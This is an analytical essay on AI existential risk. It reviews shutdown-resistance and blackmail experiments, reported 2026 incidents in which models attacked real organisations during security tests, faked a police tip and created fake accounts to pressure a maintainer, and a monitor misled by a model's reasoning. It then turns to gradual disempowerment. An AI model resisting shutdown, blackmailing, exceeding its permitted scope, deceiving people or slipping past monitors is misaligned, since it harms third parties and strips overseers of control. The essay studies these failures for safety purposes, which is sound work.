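Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs at first, and in 84 per cent when they told it in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied every time once they explained that shutdown took priority over everything else and that asking for the next problem was the way to carry it out. The same explanation worked for o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them, which is when a survival instinct should have been most visible. They also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

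The models in this test probably resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish their work. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, fits this explanation.

This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine also avoids shutdown only for the sake of its task. A model that dodges a shutdown script to finish maths problems does the same on a small scale. The disagreement is over how much control instructions give. If one sentence in plain English can put shutdown above every other aim, developers have an easy remedy, and it should work better as models get better at understanding what people mean. Those who worry more reply that nobody can write a sentence for every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks will reward models for finding more such shortcuts. Neither experiment settles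 this, since each involved one short task. It would be a much worse sign if a model carried an aim of its own from one task to the next and kept pursuing it despite clear instructions.

Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models, a behavior the researchers call peer preservation. This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a human habit of protecting others, or that there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". Peer preservation is a practical concern because many companies plan to have one AI system supervise another.

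The experiments also give little support to the idea that some models are generally rebellious and others are not. OpenAI's o3 was among the models that resisted shutdown most, but it blackmailed in only 9 per cent of runs in its adapted test and never suppressed evidence for Rivasseau's criminal chief executive. GPT-4.1 blackmailed an executive in 80 per cent of runs and obeyed the criminal chief executive in all ten runs of that test. These models seem to respond to the details of each situation, so it is risky to predict from one test how a model would behave in another, let alone in a catastrophe.

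### From a maths test to an existential catastrophe

Thorstad calls the inference from such results to existential risk the Empirical Argument. Its three steps are that some models resist shutdown now, that some future models will too without substantial intervention, and that some of those will resist even when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

The experiments establish the first step, as long as "resist" implies nothing about motives. The second step is plausible, since the three models that resisted most were also the most capable of the 13. But it applies only "without substantial intervention", and developers do intervene when test results are embarrassing, so it could be true and still be a poor guide to the models people will use.

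Thorstad's main objections are to the third step. He points out that the maths task involved no serious harm and that it was one task in one study. Most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and he thinks the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then eliminated the resistance in the models they tested by explaining the request better. An agent about to cause a catastrophe would presumably get an urgent request that gives a reason.

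These objections are convincing about the maths task, but the oxygen scenario counts against them. If models became more cooperative as the harm increased, few would have let Kyle die, but many did. The scenario was artificial, and many models may have guessed that it was, but it is the closest either experiment came to testing whether higher stakes make a model stop.

Beyond the third step, the argument's defenders need to show that the problem is hard to solve. In Thorstad's terms, they need to show that it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, doesn't try to prevent such requests, and is otherwise good at its job. Some researchers, including Turner and colleagues in their work on agents that keep their options open, have tried to prove such results mathematically.

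Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone presses it. He proves, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, that it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that this leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting in the street than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request also carries information, because people who urgently ask an agent to stop have probably noticed a danger. An agent that cared about the danger, or about what people want, would therefore have a reason to comply that Thornley's agent lacks. Anyone defending the argument would have to show that future agents will care about neither.

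Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have produced the right behaviour in training. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. Swapping the rewards for those two outcomes, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, turns any set of rewards that favours shutdown into one that fits the training just as well but leads a patient enough agent to avoid shutdown. Adding more states of the same kind makes shutdown arbitrarily unlikely.

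Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is very unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases. This is a good reply to the theorem. But Anthropic later found that Claude had learned to behave well in conversation but not when it had tools and a task, so what a model learns in training doesn't always carry over as well as the snake example suggests.

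### The case for treating the results as a warning

No safe experiment could test the third step directly, because that would take a system able to cause an existential catastrophe. People who accept only direct evidence will get it too late, so it makes sense to look for bad tendencies in systems still too weak to do much damage, and to ask whether the causes of those tendencies will persist. Lynch and colleagues thought in 2025 that they would, because models from competing companies behaved similarly, which suggested "a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models" rather than a quirk of one developer's methods.

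In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make the same case for a new set of simulations, in which agents secretly altered code, helped hide a fraud and mislabelled data. They call these behaviours "early warning signs" that developers should study before giving agents more authority. They also warn that their failure rates are a poor basis for ranking models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

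Experiments of this kind can be valuable even if they don't warn of extinction. The blackmail experiment gave Anthropic evidence of a gap in its training, which the company could look for and fix. Whether the same gap would affect humanity's survival depends on how much power future agents have and whether the fixes still work for them.

### What it costs to design for the worst case

The third step also matters to engineers, because designing an agent for the catastrophic case can make it worse at ordinary work. Thorstad illustrates this safety tax with research by Cullen and colleagues, who train simple agents not to care how long they keep running. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and some can get extra moves by pressing a button. The researchers want each agent to be equally likely to end up with a run of any available length, which they measure as:

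Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here L is the length of the run, and the sum covers every possible length l. They also measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length.

An agent trained in this way doesn't favour longer runs, so it has no reason to resist shutdown to get one. But it also ignores longer runs when they would be worth having. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long run and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 on average. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because it collects everything available in the time it has. Thorstad compares it to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying if he goes to jail, and also better off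 not paying if he doesn't. The man ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores that the button affects how long it has.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. A company also can't use the loss in a grid of coins to estimate how much such training would reduce the performance of a real office agent. But the example shows that the two concerns can call for different engineering. Giving an agent a clear instruction to stop when told sacrifices almost nothing, whereas removing its preferences about its own future is worth a large loss in performance only if the third step has a reasonable chance of being true.

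### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to how researchers have studied such behaviour. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and was said to have signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

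Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI research: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretations. They compare the shutdown test to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then saying that another is better, and argue that nobody would call the model an existential risk if it wavered between the two. They object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think a language model resembles an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

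The complaint about anecdotes is unfair to Lynch and colleagues, who ran their tests many times and included control prompts. The complaint about contrived scenarios is fairer, because the controls removed the threat and the goal conflict, so they couldn't show what a model would do under the same pressure with an honest way out. The dessert comparison may well be right about why models waver, but the consequences are different, because an agent that disables a shutdown script out of confusion has still disabled it. Similarly, unlike an actor, an agent playing a blackmailer might actually send the threats if it has a real email account.

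Summerfield and colleagues say they take existential risk seriously and want better methods for that reason. They argue that a model that is merely capable of scheming is much less worrying than one that tends to scheme, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. Rivasseau's experiment illustrates that this depends on who gives the orders.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* offers another explanation that doesn't involve malign intent. It places blackmail at the far end of a range of human bargains that includes ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Models learn the whole range from human writing and are likely to reproduce the coercive end when the stakes are high and there are few alternatives. On this view, developers can make coercion rarer but can't eliminate it, and the main danger is that AI will spread familiar human tactics faster and more widely than institutions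 can handle. This spread would turn small failures into large ones without any agent wanting to take over, though the paper would still need to show that the result could be permanent.

### Retraining Claude

In later Anthropic research, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for such behaviour. They also considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded it or whether it was a side effect of other training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. When one of these models was put in charge of a company's email, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. Consistent with the comparison to an actor, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related test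 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
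- When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.
- Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice worked just as well, with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set.

In separate experiments, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

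For existential risk, the most important result is how far the training carried over to other situations. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem without solving it. The training on advice did carry over, both to the tests and to an older version of the broader audit, even though Claude faced no dilemma of its own in that training. This gives some reason to hope that a fix for today's agents will also help with later ones. But the evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They write that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk,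 and that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports perfect results on the agentic misalignment test for its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. The earliest of these results deserve some suspicion. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Anthropic also chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5, because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests. In a document that Willison quotes, the company explained that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real extreme situations. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, as Lynch and colleagues report in their 2026 update. Recognition therefore probably accounts for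 some of the improvement, though 7 per cent is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent.

Although blackmail scores have fallen, Anthropic judges the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low" but higher than it was for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this judgment from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 in a post titled *Claude Opus 4.8*, attributes the increase to models' capabilities improving faster than alignment methods.

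## The break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The testers had asked the models to hack something, so the hacking alone wasn't misalignment. But the models also attacked organisations that had no part in the tests, which nobody had asked them to do.

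### What the companies reported

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It discovered a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, covers all four.

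In each case, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional target's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The four incidents were:

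- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't solve its exercise, found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. It copied users' data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
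- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to finish. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it broke into a third party's system instead.

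Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created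 fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

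In one of these cases, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The model was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out when it came to a police page about the case. It claimed in the tip to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

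The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police told reporters they first heard of it when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

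Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because nothing was blocking the model. It invented a witness when it had an open-ended task and a form to fill in.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic argued that the models had been told they had no internet access, so they had some reason to assume that whatever they found was part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

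By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. It admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The internal model's behaviour also looked less encouraging than before. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

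Anthropic still considered the misalignment narrow. Each model worked alone on its assigned exercise, and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the task. It thought the incidents were more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment.

Some outside commentators had doubted from the start that the models were the main problem. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had said the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's case in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, analysts asked whether the disclosure was partly marketing and pointed out that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. That is true, but the prompts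 asked for attacks on fictional targets, and the prompting doesn't explain why a model would carry on after noticing that a target was real.

The noze article *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* objects that the September assessment contradicts what the company said in July, and Anthropic largely concedes this. A company investigating its own product has an obvious interest in blaming a misconfigured network, and Anthropic's first explanation did blame one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the episode is a good argument for outside investigators. It has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

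### The PyPI incident without extinction

An investigator with no opinion about human extinction could still learn a lot from the Mythos 5 incident. The most obvious cause was a misconfiguration that let the test machines reach the internet without the knowledge of Anthropic or its partner firm, Irregular. Checking every connection beforehand would probably have prevented the attack, and Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

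The model's authority was also unclear, because the prompt didn't say which systems it could attack. Anthropic initially thought a clear statement would probably have been enough, but its later experiments only partly support this. Researchers replayed the run and reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A limit stated once at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might therefore have had little effect by the end.

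Clear limits worked better on Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company but treated access as permitted. It took some action against the company in about 69 per cent of replays. This fell to 23 per cent when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the person running the test prohibited it.

Mythos 5 also had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Researchers later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for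 about 1 per cent of its actions during the incident.

Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malicious software. Mythos 5 used login details from one of these companies to enter its live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour.

Anthropic took much longer to notice. It identified the incident on 24 July, a day after starting the review that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had detected the activity. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but went unnoticed until August because the first review had missed that set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

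To prevent such break-ins, companies should isolate their test environments, tell models which systems they may attack, monitor tests during each run and hold outside partners to the same standards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes of this kind. For these tests, the company had switched off the filters it puts on its released models. It found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

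Isolating AI models from the internet can prevent break-ins during tests, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on a view about superintelligence. But many companies want agents that can use the internet, and those agents need either reliable outside controls or enough restraint of their own.

### The same incident as evidence about stronger agents

The difference between recklessness and concealment matters for existential risk because a reckless agent leaves evidence that developers can find and learn from, as Anthropic did, while an agent that conceals its aims could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

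Mythos 5 looks mainly reckless. It wrote openly about its plans and left a full record. Researchers also ran replays in which they inserted a line stating clearly that the model had reached a live host on the public internet. In these replays it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An agent that cared only about the flag would have had no reason to stop.

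Weaker evidence had no such effect. In another experiment, researchers added strong hints that the system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays with output stating that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the rate at which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45 per cent.

Some signs also suggest that Mythos 5's stated beliefs weren't entirely sincere. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when researchers described the question as private. Tools for interpreting its internal activity sometimes suggested doubts that it hadn't written down, though Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive. The model could have been deceiving itself as much as anyone else.

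Whatever the model believed, its reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, another AI model that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. An agent can therefore get past a monitor without intending to hide anything. This is probably the most worrying finding for people who hope to supervise stronger agents by reading their reasoning.

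The AISI incident complicates the claim that Mythos 5 was reckless but not deceptive. Anthropic's statement about concealment covers only its own four incidents, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the fake accounts in the AISI case "a severe form of dishonesty". Deceiving a stranger to finish a task is different from deceiving the people in charge, but an agent that does the first has at least some of the skills needed for the second. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with that model, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one transcript.

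Mythos 5 was also very persistent. It spent most of its session trying to get an account on PyPI, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number, and it was preparing another malicious package when time ran out. Such persistence would make a stronger agent with a bad goal more dangerous. But Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal its testers had given it, and the other incidents suggest that Claude models sometimes give up their tasks, which Bostrom's paperclip machine would never do because quitting produces no paperclips. The early Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit. When researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to end its exercise, it ended the exercise every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

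It is harder to know whether Anthropic's fixes would hold for more capable models. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another test, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted environment in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in its comparison, so more capable models aren't always more reckless.

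But these tests were simulations, and the newer models did serious harm only after stating that they were in one. That may excuse the harm, though a model that keeps mistaking real situations for simulations is dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason to take the results seriously. In AISI's simulated versions of its incident, they found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

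Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. If awareness explains it, the models might behave worse in real use. Suspecting a test can also have opposing effects, since a model may attack more freely if it thinks its victims are fake and less freely if it thinks someone is judging it.

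Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training. It suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks, helps explain why some models cross boundaries more often than others. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It did not detect the problem with Mythos 5 in its tests before release, and added tests for this behaviour only afterwards. Learning from failures in this way works as long as people can recover from the first failure.

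Even on a pessimistic reading, the incident provides little evidence about whether AI systems could take lasting control of the world. It gives some support to the assumption that small failures can grow, because public software repositories could plausibly spread one agent's mistake to many organisations at once. But an automated defence removed this package within an hour, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 sought any access beyond what it needed to win the exercise.

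### Which findings each analysis needs

| Finding | Preventing a repeat | Judging stronger agents |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines had internet access by mistake | Yes | No |
| The prompt didn't say which systems were in scope | Yes | No |
| Security companies were affected, and one lost login details | Yes | No |
| Anthropic found the incident only by searching old transcripts | Yes | Yes |
| The model discounted evidence that the systems were real | Yes | Yes |
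| Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns | Yes | Yes |
| The model's reasoning misled a monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Newer models did serious harm less often in simulations | Yes | Yes |
| The model had no apparent goal beyond its task | No | Yes |
| Its internal activity hinted at unstated doubts | No | Yes |

Both analyses use findings about how the model behaves and how well people can supervise it. A company that fears only lawsuits and a researcher who fears extinction would both want these findings, so the two concerns share some evidence. The company and the researcher would probably disagree about when the investigation was finished. The company could reasonably close the case once it had isolated its tests and its monitors reliably caught this kind of attack, but the researcher would want to keep it open until someone had explained why Mythos 5 reasoned as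 it did.

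## Gradual disempowerment: existential risk without a rogue agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if developers fixed everything that went wrong in the 2026 break-ins and every AI agent did what its user or employer intended. In this account, people lose influence without any agent needing to deceive anyone or seize power, because companies, governments and audiences find AI cheaper or better than people at one job after another.

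### How people could lose influence

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" when it broadly produces what people want, so here the word describes societies as well as AI systems. People keep institutions aligned partly deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives even a selfish government some reason to keep its population healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

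In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People spend what they earn from work, so companies mostly make things that people want. If AI did most of the work, much less of the money would go to workers. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do. Early signs could be misleading, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise in the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

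The state could change in a similar way. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to keep its population productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Governments also rely on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. An automated security force might not refuse, and it could stop a protest before it grew.

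Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going with few human followers. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

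These losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Andrew Critch, whom the paper quotes, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with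 pollution, resource depletion and war as possible final causes. His personal estimate is far above most of the forecasts in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts.

### Why obedient agents might not prevent it

A logistics company might ask an agent how to cut costs, and the agent might honestly recommend replacing the dispatchers. A finance ministry might ask another agent how to raise revenue, and that agent might sensibly answer that data centres will bring in more than retraining the dispatchers would. If most companies and ministries take advice like this, people lose their bargaining power even though no agent has misbehaved. Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions could drift away from human interests in this way even if every AI system pursued exactly the goals its users had set.

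An agent aligned with humanity as a whole might warn people about the drift and help them stop it, but that is a more demanding kind of alignment than companies usually want to buy. A logistics company, for example, wants an agent that serves the company. Alignment with humanity also requires humanity to have interests definite enough for an agent to serve, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. The paper describes control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset goals, which people can lose through many small delegations that each made sense at the time.

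Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. These remedies have little to do with training agents to behave. They expect direct limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. In January 2025 they wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

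Faked test results from an office agent are therefore poor evidence about the risk of gradual disempowerment. Such misbehavior might even slow disempowerment, since a company that can't trust its agents has a reason to keep its staff.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ordinary failures matter much more in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paperclip machine. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts accumulative risk with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad only in combination.

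In her main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake video and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use badly secured household devices to attack infrastructure. Society copes with each of these problems until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable. Previously minor errors in AI systems spread through healthcare and communications. People riot, and governments can't restore order because people no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

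Kasirzadeh argues that the attack on the power grids, though it looks like a decisive event, leads to collapse only because earlier damage had weakened society. A stronger society would have suffered badly for a month but repaired the grids.

People often separate existential risks from other AI risks by how far the harm spreads and whether society can recover. Kasirzadeh gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who said in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". This division works for sorting outcomes but not causes, because how much a small failure matters depends on the condition of everything around it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package before it could spread widely, but the same package could do far more harm if the repositories, the companies that check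 packages and the hospitals using the software were all already in trouble. Ranking incidents only by the damage they did would miss this possibility.

However, calling a failure a step towards collapse tells us very little if any failure could be one. Kasirzadeh limits the idea to "critically significant" disruptions but leaves the threshold for later work. Small failures can also make a society more resilient. The 2026 break-ins, for example, led Anthropic to change how it runs tests. Anyone claiming that agent failures are accumulating dangerously would have to show that they do damage faster than people learn from them.

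Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group also disagree about how a dangerous future would look to the people living in it. Kasirzadeh's scenario is full of visible breakdowns, while theirs could have low crime, efficient services and rapid growth. Making agents more reliable would remove some of the disruptions in her scenario, but would also make it easier for companies and governments to do without people.

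### Dangerous power in human hands

A catastrophe without a rogue agent could also be sudden. Nielsen, who thinks the central danger is the power that superintelligence confers, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A system that helped would be doing what its user asked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did try to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens, and according to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found that it had enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

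Nielsen argues that training systems to refuse harmful requests won't solve the problem, because armies, open-source groups and others will want systems with different limits, and because limits are cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. One developer's success with alignment therefore doesn't protect anyone from a system that somebody else has built or altered.

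Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work can increase the danger. He compares it to a swimmer who starts lifting weights to strengthen weak arms and gets so absorbed in it that the swimming suffers. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success. That success helped set off the race to build more powerful systems. He would rather see more work on institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

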